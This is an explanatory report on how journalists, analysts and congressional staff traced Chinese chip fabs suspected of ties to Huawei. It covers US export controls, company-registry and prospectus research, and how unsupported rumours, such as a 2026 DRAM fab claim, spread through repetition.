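# Open-source investigations of Huawei-linked and undisclosed chip fabs in China

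## What investigators were looking for, and why it was hard to see

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Since 2022, journalists, industry analysts, think tanks and US congressional staff have tried to map a group of Chinese fabs with suspected ties to Huawei, the Shenzhen-based telecommunications and smartphone company, or to other Chinese firms under US sanctions. They work mainly from open sources, which are materials available to outsiders, such as commercial satellite images, company registers, tender notices, trade statistics and local news. They also interview people in the industry. Finding a fab, which is an enormous building, was usually easier than learning who controlled it, whom it supplied and how advanced its chips were. US export rules gave the fabs' backers good reason to keep those details quiet.

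### From building site to working chips

A modern fab takes about three years, $10 billion and 6,000 construction workers to build, according to Intel figures cited in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). Builders first put up the shell, a heavy frame with floors stiff enough to keep vibration away from the machines, and the electrical, water-purification and gas plants beside it. Contractors then turn the inside into a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The tools, called wafer fabrication equipment, arrive next. These machines coat, pattern, etch, clean and measure wafers, and engineers need months to connect and tune them.

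A fab starts with trial wafers and small batches and increases production slowly, while its roof looks much the same throughout. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this increase at SN1, a Shanghai fab run by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SN1 made 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 and 6,000 in June 2020. SMIC said the fab had capacity for 15,000 a month at the end of that year, against a target of 35,000.

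Inside a fab, a wafer passes through hundreds of steps, many of which repeat the same cycle. One machine lays down a thin film, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, which works like a stencil, and developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps. An etching machine removes the film under the gaps, and the cycle begins again with the next layer. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies.

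Engineers group chip manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes and label them in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 14 nm and 7 nm. A smaller number means a more advanced process. The number once matched the size of a feature on the chip, but Grunewald and Phenicie advise reading it today as a generation label, like 4G or 5G.

How finely a machine can print a chip's pattern depends heavily on the wavelength of its light. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines, and the Netherlands has barred it from selling them to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A fab can still reach 7 nm with DUV by splitting one fine pattern over several exposures, but this takes longer and adds chances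 for error. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had done this by 2018. SMIC, which had no EUV machines, was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, as CSIS notes.

The same machines serve old and new nodes, which makes it hard for investigators to tell what a fab produces. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab moving from 14 nm to smaller nodes can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment. A plant that makes 28 nm chips, as its owner declares, and one that makes 7 nm chips may therefore look alike from above and have fairly similar equipment invoices.

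A fab's output of working chips depends on its wafer starts and its yield. Wafer starts per month, the usual measure of capacity, are the number of wafers the fab begins to process each month. Yield is the share of dies that work. In a hypothetical case from CSIS, a fab that starts 35,000 wafers a month, with 550 phone chips on each and no defects, would make enough chips for 231 million phones a year. At a 50% yield, it would make enough for half as many.

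Actual yield figures are hard to find. Unnamed industry sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent in 2023, while TSMC had reached 76 percent in its early 7 nm production in 2017. AI processors are much larger than phone chips, so fewer fit on a wafer and each flaw wastes more silicon. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times reported an insiders' estimate of about 40 percent for advanced chips made with older lithography tools, compared with the usual 80 percent.

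### The export rules

The Entity List is a US Commerce Department register of foreign companies and other organisations. Anyone who sells or transfers American technology to a listed party needs a licence, which officials may refuse (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). The department announced Huawei's listing in May 2019 over alleged dealings with Iran in breach of sanctions. The legal text, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the list. It required a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, with a presumption of refusal. It also named 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, on the ground that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the listing. The bureau later added 46 more.

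A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds names to the US Entity List by majority vote. Each addition must rest on "specific and articulable facts", so someone has to collect those facts for each company.

The 2019 listing restricted American exports, so it did not stop Huawei from paying foreign factories such as TSMC's to make chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. In May 2020 the department applied a version of its foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of US technology. At first this version covered only chips that HiSilicon had designed, but in August 2020 the department extended it to all chips made with US technology and bound for Huawei.

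Huawei suffered heavy damage, with revenue falling 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. In early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019. The company now needed fabs inside China, and those fabs depended on foreign machines. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment used in a 7 nm plant.

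The US Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 on looser terms. Officials were to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any machines are used only at those nodes, so the condition blocked little besides EUV equipment. Suppliers could also still sell restricted items if they obtained a licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers and $61 billion for Huawei's, according to a Reuters count cited by CSIS.

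On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department added controls that applied regardless of the buyer's name. American suppliers now needed a licence to equip any fab in China that they knew made advanced chips, and the department would refuse applications by default. The rule defined advanced chips as logic chips (processors) at 16 nm or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nm or below, and NAND (storage) with 128 layers or more. With few exceptions, it also covered sales to a fab whose node the supplier did not know.

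Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of certain types of chipmaking machine in 2023. But according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, neither country had yet adopted the US list of named buyers or the US end-use test. A fab on the US list could therefore still receive some advanced equipment from those two countries.

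Washington has kept revising its export controls. Among many other changes, the October 2023 update altered how a DRAM process is measured. Patel and colleagues say this moved the memory maker CXMT from just inside the restricted range to just outside it, with no change in its manufacturing. In December 2024 the Commerce Department put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need, and added 140 names to the Entity List. An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers remote access to AI chips in data centres abroad. It also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

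In December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would restrict most of the DUV machines that China can still buy. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts China's imports of immersion systems, the more advanced kind of DUV machine, at roughly 90 a year in 2024 and 2025.

### The gap between a name and a controller

Historically, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the listing of a parent company did not extend to a legally distinct subsidiary that was not itself on the list. A toolmaker that checked such a subsidiary against the list would find nothing. The toolmaker still could not ship if it knew that the goods would end up with a listed party or in an advanced production line, but a discreet buyer could withhold that information. An unlisted company that declared an older node could therefore buy most of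 the machines that Huawei could not, even if Huawei directed it.

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. By their account, Huawei controlled both, along with suppliers of materials, optics and equipment. They also described two SMIC fabs that were formally separate, only one of which was listed. An automated overhead track, or "wafer bridge", connected the two, making them one factory for production purposes.

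The investigators assume that such neighbouring fabs share machines, but they infer this from the layout. A common street or a covered track shows that the fabs could share machines, but not how often they do. People in the industry also disagree about the wider charge of diversion. An earlier SemiAnalysis article accused SMIC of buying tools for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. One industry source told CSIS that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was rampant, while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false. CSIS saw no proof either way.

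In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close the gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another. It was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027.

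National Law Review stresses that the rule depends on ownership, not control, so it would miss part of the problem even if it were in force. For example, if a city investment fund owned a plant and Huawei's engineers ran it, the rule would not automatically cover it, though the exporter might have reason to look more closely.

### The companies

"Huawei-linked" is a loose term for several of the firms below. It can mean that Huawei owns a company, funds it, staffs it or directs it, and each claim needs its own evidence. This report relies on Patel and colleagues for the products of PXW, SwaySure and Pengjin, and for the positions of Pengjin and Pensun beside their neighbours.

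| Name | Reported products | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and phones; chip designs through HiSilicon | Shenzhen |
| SMIC | Logic chips for other companies, down to the 7 nm class | Most advanced fabs in Shanghai; others elsewhere, including Shenzhen |
| PXW | Advanced logic chips | Shenzhen |
| SwaySure | DRAM | Shenzhen |
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking machines | Shenzhen |
| Pensun | Chips at older nodes | Shenzhen, next to a SMIC fab |
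| Pengjin | Chips made of gallium nitride, a material for power and radio electronics | Shenzhen, across the street from PXW |
| Fujian Jinhua | DRAM | Jinjiang, Fujian province |
| Qingdao SiEn | Chips for other companies, at older nodes | Qingdao, Shandong province |

### Undisclosed and hidden

An undisclosed fab is a visible plant registered by a company, but its controller, customer or manufacturing process is not public. A hidden fab is one whose existence the owner conceals from the party trying to verify an agreement. Nearly all the Chinese cases are undisclosed fabs. Pengjin's site, for instance, had a company name attached and appeared on commercial satellite images during construction. The dispute was over Huawei's role and where the machines would end up.

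Newspaper accounts of "secret" Huawei fabs tend to blur the difference between tying a known building to Huawei and finding a hidden fab. The first task requires records and witnesses, while the second requires searching a country without knowing whether there is anything to find. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The public record is also biased, because a fab that stayed hidden would not appear in it.

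## How the first leads surfaced

In the investigations of Huawei-linked fabs that reporters have described, somebody named a company or a place first, and satellite images came later. The likeliest exception is the Financial Times's 2025 story about a chip complex in Guanlan, on the edge of Shenzhen, which used Planet Labs satellite images to show the buildings going up. But the newspaper also spoke to people close to the manufacturers and visited the site, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, and rumours had circulated since 2023. The South Korean outlet The Elec also used satellite images, to count the fabs of the memory start-up SwaySure, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, but SwaySure had by then been in the news for about three years.

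Reporters seldom publish their first tip, and an analyst who searched the images and found nothing would have had nothing to publish. The published cases therefore show that tips from people work, but they can't show that a blind search would fail. Searching outward from a known plant is much easier than searching a whole country. Anyone already watching PXW, for instance, could have seen Pengjin's building go up across the street.

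### Reports from inside the industry, 2020 to 2022

One early lead described a planned production line, before there was a finished building to examine. In November 2020 the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported, citing chip engineers and executives familiar with the project, that the line would help Huawei survive US sanctions. It would begin with experimental 45 nm chips, move to 28 nm by the end of 2021 and reach 20 nm by late 2022. That would be good enough for most of Huawei's 5G network equipment, but one executive briefed on the plans said it would not help with smartphones, which need more advanced chips. People inside a project can describe its schedule accurately, but the project may still fall behind.

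Nikkei Asia had a narrower lead in January 2022. Citing people briefed on the matter, *Huawei bets big on chip packaging to counter U.S. clampdown* reported that Huawei was working with Quliang Electronics, a little-known company that was quickly adding capacity in the city of Quanzhou. Packaging is the final step before a chip goes onto a circuit board, and American companies control less of the technology for it than for making the chips themselves, as ForexLive (2022) noted when it relayed the story. Packaging plants are not fabs, but the story gave outsiders a company and a city to check.

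Bloomberg's report on PXW followed in October 2022, in the week Washington announced its new chip controls, and described the Shenzhen start-up as a way for Huawei to get around US sanctions. A former Huawei executive had set up the company in June 2021, according to Asia Times, and it expected to receive its machines in 2023 and begin 28 nm production in 2025. Anyone could check the founder's career, and toolmakers would know about the company's equipment orders, but only someone close to the company could say what its purpose was.

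Bloomberg published well before production was due to start, early enough for the lead to be useful. Nikkei Asia later supported the tie to Huawei, reporting that PXW had become an important base for Huawei's chip research and pilot production lines, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which carried the reporting. The first reports had described PXW as a 28 nm supplier, a somewhat different role, though one building could serve both purposes.

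### The industry association's warning

On 22 August 2023 Bloomberg reported a much broader claim from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a Washington trade group for chipmakers, that Huawei was building a collection of secret fabs across China (summarised in Business Today's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns*, 2023). The association said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three others. Huawei was also receiving an estimated $30 billion in state funding from the central government and the city of Shenzhen, according to Espreso's *Huawei is likely building secret network across China to produce chips* (2023).

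TRT World reported that building under other companies' names might let Huawei buy American equipment indirectly. *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, from Tom's Hardware, listed the five fabs. The table's last column comes from TrendForce's account of a 2025 Financial Times report that cited the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Company | Huawei's alleged part, 2023 | Products, 2023 | Products, 2025 |
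|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Acquired the fab | Ordinary DRAM | Memory |
| Qingdao Si'En | Acquired the fab | Microcontrollers and power chips, 28 to 180 nm | Power chips |
| PXW | Helping to build it | Image sensors and radio chips | Older logic chips |
| Pensun | Helping to build it | Logic chips, 28 and 40 nm | Older logic chips |
| SwaySure | A future customer | Memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables | Memory for Huawei's cars and consumer devices |

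Tom's Hardware added that Huawei was helping with at least three more fabs. That looks like double counting, since two acquired plants and three under construction already make five.

The secondhand accounts leave the association's evidence unclear and differ on how its warning became public. *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (2023) reports that Bloomberg obtained a presentation the association had given to its members. Verdict wrote that the association warned Bloomberg in person. A leaked presentation would suggest that the association was telling its members what it believed, while briefing a journalist would look more like a campaign.

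Its members were reasonably well placed to hear about the Chinese plants, since chipmakers buy from the same toolmakers as those plants and compete for some of the same engineers. They also had an interest in the outcome, because American producers of older-generation chips would gain from anything that slowed Chinese competition. China was planning about 23 fabs and hoped to hold more than half of the world's capacity for those chips by around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. The members' interest is a reason to want another source for the larger figures, though it doesn't make the claim false.

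The list of names has held up best. Some months later Bloomberg reported, in a story that ran in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, that the Biden administration was considering sanctions on Si'En, SwaySure and Pensun. The Financial Times's 2025 account of Huawei's network included at least four of the five names. TrendForce's summary gives the fifth as "PSR", presumably an error for PST, Pensun's abbreviation. The US government's agreement is some evidence for the list, because an Entity List entry requires supporting facts. But outsiders can't tell whether officials gathered those facts themselves or started from the association's list, so the two may not be fully independent.

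Other parts of the warning have weaker support. "Acquired" is hard to reconcile with Tsai and Li's report that Qingdao's state-asset agency oversees Si'En, although ownership and control can differ. Nikkei Asia now describes Fujian Jinhua as a former memory maker whose production line Chinese companies use to test new equipment and materials. The $30 billion figure remains the association's estimate, and TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* still attributed it to the association in July 2026.

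### What different kinds of lead are worth

SwaySure shows how much an investigator could learn without an inside source. The company registered in March 2022. In June it announced that it had hired Yukio Sakamoto, the former head of the Japanese memory maker Elpida, as chief strategy officer. A company register showed 5 billion yuan ($747 million) of capital and a single owner, a Shenzhen state fund, according to Deng and Pan in *Tech war*. The company's name, city, product and legal owner were public more than a year before the association's warning, which added the link to Huawei.

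A lead can therefore be strong evidence that a plant exists but weak evidence of who is behind it. The table grades each kind of lead on both points. The grades are judgements based on what each kind of source can see and what it stands to gain, and a particular source may deserve a higher or lower grade.

| Kind of lead | Plant exists | Huawei's role | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
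| Local government announcement or company filing | Strong | Weak | Officials like large investment figures and early opening dates, and can leave out the customer |
| Equipment supplier | Strong | Medium | Knows the order and the delivery address; may want to protect its own sales or stop a rival's |
| Current or former staff | Strong | Medium to strong | May hold a grudge, or may know only one department |
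| Job advertisement | Medium | Weak | Gives a place and a skill, but the employer can omit the customer |
| Competitor or trade association | Medium | Medium | Often second-hand, and gains if governments act on it |
| Anonymous social media account | Weak | Weak | Nobody can judge its access or motive |

Headline investment figures need particular care. In June 2022, Table.Media's *Memory chip champion planned* (2022), relying on Taiwanese websites, reported that Shenzhen funds would put 300 billion yuan into a SwaySure factory due in early 2024. That is 60 times the company's registered capital. A project can spend more than the company's registered capital, but a gap this large calls for evidence of actual contracts.

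Employees are often the best source on who controls a plant, provided they describe something they saw. According to Tsai and Li, an unnamed insider told South Korean media that even factory employees talked of Huawei operating the plants, but this is workplace rumour passed on by one person. An employee who had reported to a Huawei manager or seen a Huawei order would be a far better witness.

### A weak lead: the DRAM plant of July 2026

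In July 2026 an X account called Semiconductor Insider, @SemiconductorsX, posted that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were setting up a memory fab in Shenzhen. According to the post, the plant would process 140,000 12-inch wafers a month and make DRAM at 28 nm. A former TSMC director would run it, with a former Elpida executive as strategist. The technology site Wccftech reported the post on 11 July. *Huawei Aims To Reduce The DRAM Supply Shortage* (Sohail, 2026) linked to the account and rated the rumour 55 percent likely, with one point out of five for corroboration.

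Later versions mostly lost that caution. The Russian article *Спасибо санкциям* (2026) ("Thanks to the sanctions") repeated the details the next day and still named Semiconductor Insider. On 13 July the trade publication DIGITIMES published *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026). The AZB's *Huawei DRAM* attributed the project's aims to "industry sources", and *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* attributed the plan to semiconductor industry analysts. Readers of either article could not have told that the claims traced back to one account.

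On 16 July the storage site Blocks & Files published *Huawei could become a DRAM fabber* (Mellor, 2026), with a summary saying that evidence was "mounting". TechRadar repeated the phrase five days later. But much of this evidence was repetition. Two outlets traced the story back. tbreak found that the capacity figure and the claims about executives all came from the one leak. An XDA Developers article, reproduced in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*, reached a similar conclusion about many of the technical details. It added that the figure of 140,000 wafers was not new and that public records showed a SwaySure production line already running.

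The 2026 story seems to have presented a four-year-old company as a new project, and a search for the two executives it mentioned would have shown this in a few minutes. One forum copy, *Huawei to make its own (HBM) memory via (unofficial) subsidiary SwaySure* (Marees), identified the new hires as Steve Liu, formerly of TSMC, and the former president of Elpida. The second description fits Yukio Sakamoto, an Elpida veteran. SwaySure had appointed him as strategist in June 2022, as *SwaySure Yukio Sakamoto to Break into DRAM Industry* (Wang, 2022) reported at the time, and he died on 15 February 2024, according to *Remembering the late Japanese memory lodestar Yukio Sakamoto* (Howarth). SwaySure's chief executive when it appointed Sakamoto was Liu Xiaoqiang, who had run several TSMC plants, according to a Taiwanese newspaper cited by Deng and Pan.

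The claim of a wider network came from two South Korean outlets, The Elec and Quasarzone. In May 2025 they cited industry sources in reporting that Huawei controlled seven companies with 11 fabs, or about 20 sites with research centres included. Tsai and Li's summary of the claim lists five fabs for Si'En, two each for PXW and Pensun, and three for SwaySure, which makes 12 rather than 11. According to the summary, at least five of the 11 could work below 7 nm. This is hard to believe because the companies have no EUV machines and the Financial Times described PXW and Pensun as makers of older chips.

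Repetition also made this figure seem stronger. The headline of Zuhair's *Huawei Strengthens Its Grip Over The Chip Supply Chain* changed "at least 11" to "over 11". In July 2026, TechRadar and Xataka's *Huawei está levantando un imperio de semiconductores* reported the 11 fabs alongside the DRAM rumour, which made two weakly supported claims appear to support each other. TechRadar also dated the first link between Huawei and SwaySure to the Financial Times's 2025 images, although the association had named SwaySure nearly two years earlier.

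The lead was weak, but the memory analyst Jim Handy gave it some support. He told Network World that he has also heard that Huawei and SwaySure are working on DRAM, starting at 28 nm. He didn't know how far they had got, but guessed that they would have a product on the market by 2028 at the latest. He doubted that a 28 nm process could make high-bandwidth memory, which several outlets gave as Huawei's reason for wanting the plant. An output of 140,000 wafers a month would also be more than half the estimated output of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which XDA put at about 265,000.

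None of these outlets reported confirmation from Huawei, SwaySure or the Chinese authorities. TechRadar wrote that Huawei "currently denies" the DRAM claims, but XDA described an earlier denial that concerned the wider network of fabs.

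## Tracing who controls a chip plant

A lead usually ends in a company's name, and the investigator then has to work out who controls that company. Huawei could own, fund, staff or direct a plant, or buy everything it makes, and each of these ties leaves different traces. A plant could have all of these ties except ownership, which is roughly what reporters allege about the Shenzhen fabs. Such ties are hard to trace through company records, which are much better at showing who holds shares.

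### From a name to an owner

The search starts in the national company registry. An entry lists a company's registered capital, address, senior officers and legal representative (the person empowered to sign for it), and usually its shareholders. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha copy the entries and let users search them by person or shareholder. For example, TechNode's *Huawei's Xu Zhijun steps down as chairman of HiSilicon Semiconductor* (2025) relied on Qichacha to report that the chief executive, Gao Ji, had replaced Xu as chairman and legal representative. HiSilicon is an easy case because Huawei owns all of it, and an entry that lists Huawei as the sole shareholder is enough to prove ownership.

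Similar company names can make ownership hard to trace. PXW is 鹏芯微 (Pengxinwei), while 鹏新旭 (Pengxinxu) is a different company. Their middle characters mean "chip" and "new", but both are written "xin" in Latin letters. English names can also differ from the Chinese ones, as with SiCarrier (Xinkailai) and SwaySure (Shengweixu). Careful investigators therefore search by the 18-character social credit code, which is unique to each company and stays the same when the company changes its name.

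The next step is to look up each shareholder, then that shareholder's shareholders, until the chain reaches a person or a government, or can't be traced further. Sayari, a company that sells corporate records, calls China "remarkably transparent" and says most chains can be followed upwards. Huawei is an exception because it is owned by a labour union committee, an arrangement Sayari found at only 794 active technology companies, or 0.02 percent of those in its database. Huawei's ownership record identifies the committee but not who makes the decisions. Shareholder records also omit private contracts, such as those under which a nominee holds shares for someone else.

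For the Shenzhen firms, the ownership chain tends to end at the city government. The city set up Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group in May 2019 to back strategic industries, and the city's state-assets commission owns all of it, according to the group's annual report, *2022 年度报告* (2023). A state fund at the end of the chain shows who holds legal title and where some of the money came from, but it doesn't show that city officials run the plant.

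Having the same state shareholder does not show that two companies belong to the same private network. According to Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2021 年度报告* (2021 annual report), the group bought the chipmaker Founder Microelectronics outright, put 1.435 billion yuan into SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary and pledged 3 billion yuan to the national chip fund through another of its own subsidiaries. If a common owner were enough to establish a link, Founder should have been among the five fabs that the Semiconductor Industry Association tied to Huawei in 2023, but it was not.

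Shared directors and addresses can reveal links that shareholder records miss, though many matches are innocent. The group's chairman, Dai Jun, also sat on the board of SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, but large shareholders normally get board seats, so his seat isn't evidence of any link beyond the shareholding. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation for a serving Huawei manager on the board of a company in which Huawei had no recorded stake. A shared address is weaker evidence than a shared director because many companies register at the same agent's office or in the same industrial park, but a shared floor or telephone number is stronger evidence than an address alone.

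Patents list the applicant and the inventors. If the same inventors appear on earlier Huawei filings, people or technology may have moved from Huawei. Many Chinese engineers share a name, so a match is more reliable if the subject and co-inventors also match. Even then, it shows only where someone used to work. Career histories have the same limitation. Huawei is one of Shenzhen's largest technology employers, so a local chip company with no former Huawei staff would be unusual. A founder from Huawei is stronger evidence of a link than a technician is, but people also leave Huawei to get away from it.

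### SiCarrier, link by link

SiCarrier makes chipmaking machines rather than chips, but it is a good example of how to work out from records who controls a company, because some of the evidence comes from the organisation that founded it.

The 2021 report of Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group lists the founding of SiCarrier among the group's own milestones for that year. This is strong evidence that the group founded SiCarrier, since it had no obvious reason to claim a company it hadn't founded. Yet in May 2025, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) still described SiCarrier as "rumored to be backed by a Shenzhen state fund". The group's report doesn't show who owns SiCarrier now, and the group's chart of its main holdings includes PXW but not SiCarrier.

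The group's owner is the city, so this chain runs from SiCarrier to the group to Shenzhen's state-assets commission. Huawei is nowhere in it.

The 2021 report sets out a plan for a "virtual IDM", in which several separate companies would together do the work of an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), a company that designs and makes its own chips. The chips would use newer materials such as gallium nitride. In the report's diagram, Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon and other local firms design the chips, Founder makes them and SiCarrier builds the equipment. So the city meant SiCarrier and HiSilicon to work in one supply chain. The diagram doesn't establish that HiSilicon agreed, placed an order or had any say in SiCarrier's management. It also concerns power and radio chips, which are very different from AI processors.

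The stronger claim about Huawei comes from the Financial Times, which reported in 2025 that SiCarrier had spun out of a Huawei laboratory. If that is right, some of its staff and know-how came from Huawei, and the founders' patents might show it. But a spin-out can later become independent of its parent. TrendForce also relays a South China Morning Post report about a 2023 SiCarrier patent for making 5 nm chips with DUV machines. The newspaper linked the patent to the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, but that link rests on a similarity between the two technologies. SMIC made the phone's chip, and a patent isn't evidence that anyone uses the method.

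TrendForce reports that SiCarrier showed about 30 machines at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but Yicai Global reports that the exhibitor was Shenzhen Xinkailai Industrial Machinery, which showed 31. The two companies share a Chinese brand name, but the US government lists them separately. Tracing who owns the machinery business therefore requires looking up Shenzhen Xinkailai as well as SiCarrier.

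The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than most of the news coverage does. The city of Shenzhen founded SiCarrier and planned for it to work alongside HiSilicon. SiCarrier probably began with people and technology from Huawei, but the source for this is a single newspaper. The claim that Huawei directs the company day to day is still an inference.

PXW's ownership is better documented, but who controls it is, if anything, less clear. It registered in June 2021 as a wholly owned subsidiary of Shenchao Technology, which was itself wholly owned by Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group. The group described PXW as a contract manufacturer of chips for cars, connected devices and mobile terminals, with a target of more than 20,000 wafers by 2025, and did not mention Huawei as a customer. Earlier reporting established that PXW's founder was a former Huawei executive. DIGITIMES went further,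 citing unnamed sources who said a senior Huawei executive was directing PXW's management from behind the scenes. That would be the most important tie to Huawei here, but company records can't confirm it.

Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group published its next annual report in June 2023, six months after the United States put PXW on its Entity List. The report no longer named PXW or SiCarrier among the group's projects. But an item called "other equity instrument investments", listed without company names, grew from about 6.0 billion to 23.1 billion yuan over 2022. Chinese accounting rules reserve this item for stakes that give the investor neither control nor significant influence.

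In the same accounts, the group left "construction in progress" blank on its consolidated balance sheet, although PXW was expecting its first machines in 2023. A parent company normally has to include an unfinished factory that belongs to a subsidiary it controls. The group may have given up its majority in PXW, its accountants may have decided that it did not control the company, or some other company may have been paying for the building. The accounts don't show which. The report mentions a review of cases of "holding the shares without holding the power" (控股不控权), but it names no company there either.

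### Customers without names

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which includes sales details that a private company can keep to itself. Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions risks, used a prospectus to study the customers of MaxOne Semiconductor, a company near Shanghai that makes probe cards, precision tools for testing chips before packaging. The 365-page document showed that more than a third of MaxOne's sales in each of three years went to "Company B", which it described only as a world-renowned chip design company.

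Kharon concluded that Company B was probably HiSilicon. Hubble Technology, Huawei's venture-capital arm, invested in MaxOne in 2021, and a senior Huawei employee who had overseen global procurement joined MaxOne's board the next year. The best evidence came from MaxOne's old job advertisements. One listed "Huawei HiSilicon" among the companies that had adopted MaxOne's products, and another mentioned a long-term business relationship with Huawei. MaxOne did disclose its second- and third-largest customers for 2024. Both were on the Entity List, and one was Quliang Electronics, the packaging firm that Nikkei Asia had linked to Huawei in 2022.

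This is a good inference because the description is narrow and MaxOne itself had advertised HiSilicon as a user, but it is unconfirmed. The advertisements show that HiSilicon bought from MaxOne but not how much, and nobody has published an invoice that matches the figures for Company B.

Kharon found the same pattern at six suppliers. Each received Huawei money, directly or through a fund, and strengthened its ties through sales, partnerships or board seats. Each then sought a listing in Shanghai and hid the name of its biggest customer. One of the six, the chip designer Triductor, made 53 percent of its sales to a "Company A". In a 2017 job advertisement, Triductor described a team working on HiSilicon's chips. In a 2021 advertisement, it said that about 300 staff worked inside "a leading domestic IC design company", without naming it. Another supplier, 3Peak, wrote in its prospectus that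 American measures could hurt its "Client A", and mentioned two campaigns that had targeted Huawei. These clues are stronger evidence than a shared shareholder, because few companies could fit all of them.

Companies have ordinary reasons to hide such a customer. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip supply chains at Georgetown University, told Kharon that no partner wants to risk being blacklisted by the US, and that worsening US-China relations and perhaps instructions from state agencies also play a part. Jeremy Chen of DSET, a Taiwanese think tank, called Hubble the "visible layer" of Huawei's evasion and said that there were "at least thousands" of less visible companies. Kharon provides no list to check this number against.

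None of the six companies is one of the disputed Shenzhen fabs. A customer that buys half of a company's output can strongly influence its prices and products but doesn't own it, and the company can still appoint its own managers and look for other buyers. The method would work on a fab that filed a prospectus, but PXW and SwaySure had little reason to file one while the city was funding them.

### From a list of names to a family tree

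The case for a single Huawei network reached Congress in October 2024, when John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They named Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn as parts of a "clandestine chip network" and asked her to cut off their supply of American machines (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). Pengxinxu appears to be Pensun under its Chinese name. The letter cites Bloomberg's report on the industry association's warning for all three firms, and besides SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn, Pensun was the only company on the association's list that Washington hadn't already sanctioned.

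In the letter, the lawmakers wrote that a state shareholder, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, ultimately controlled both SwaySure and PXW. They argued that because the US government had listed PXW as a diversion risk, its sister companies should carry the same risk. They added that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure and that it did research with Huawei.

The letter's footnotes offer weak support for its claims. As sources on SwaySure's owner, executives and research, the lawmakers cited a post on Baidu's discussion forum and a page on its question-and-answer site titled "Is Shengweixu related to Huawei?" The forum post's title mentions a memory patent from "HW" and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not SwaySure. The lawmakers also cited a post on the programmers' site CSDN for Pengxinxu's place among Shenzhen's chip plants. Another footnote is hard to reconcile with the claim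 about Huawei executives, because the headline of the article it cites describes SwaySure's leaders as a former TSMC plant manager and a former president of Elpida. Other managers may have come from Huawei, but the letter doesn't name them.

The ownership claim could easily be true. Company-register data from 2022 listed a Shenzhen state fund as SwaySure's only owner, and this group is an obvious candidate. The group's own reports don't settle the matter. SwaySure registered in March 2022, but it is missing from the 2021 report's timeline, which runs into the first half of 2022, and from the text of the 2022 report. The lawmakers cited better evidence elsewhere in the letter, including Bloomberg's visits to plant sites.

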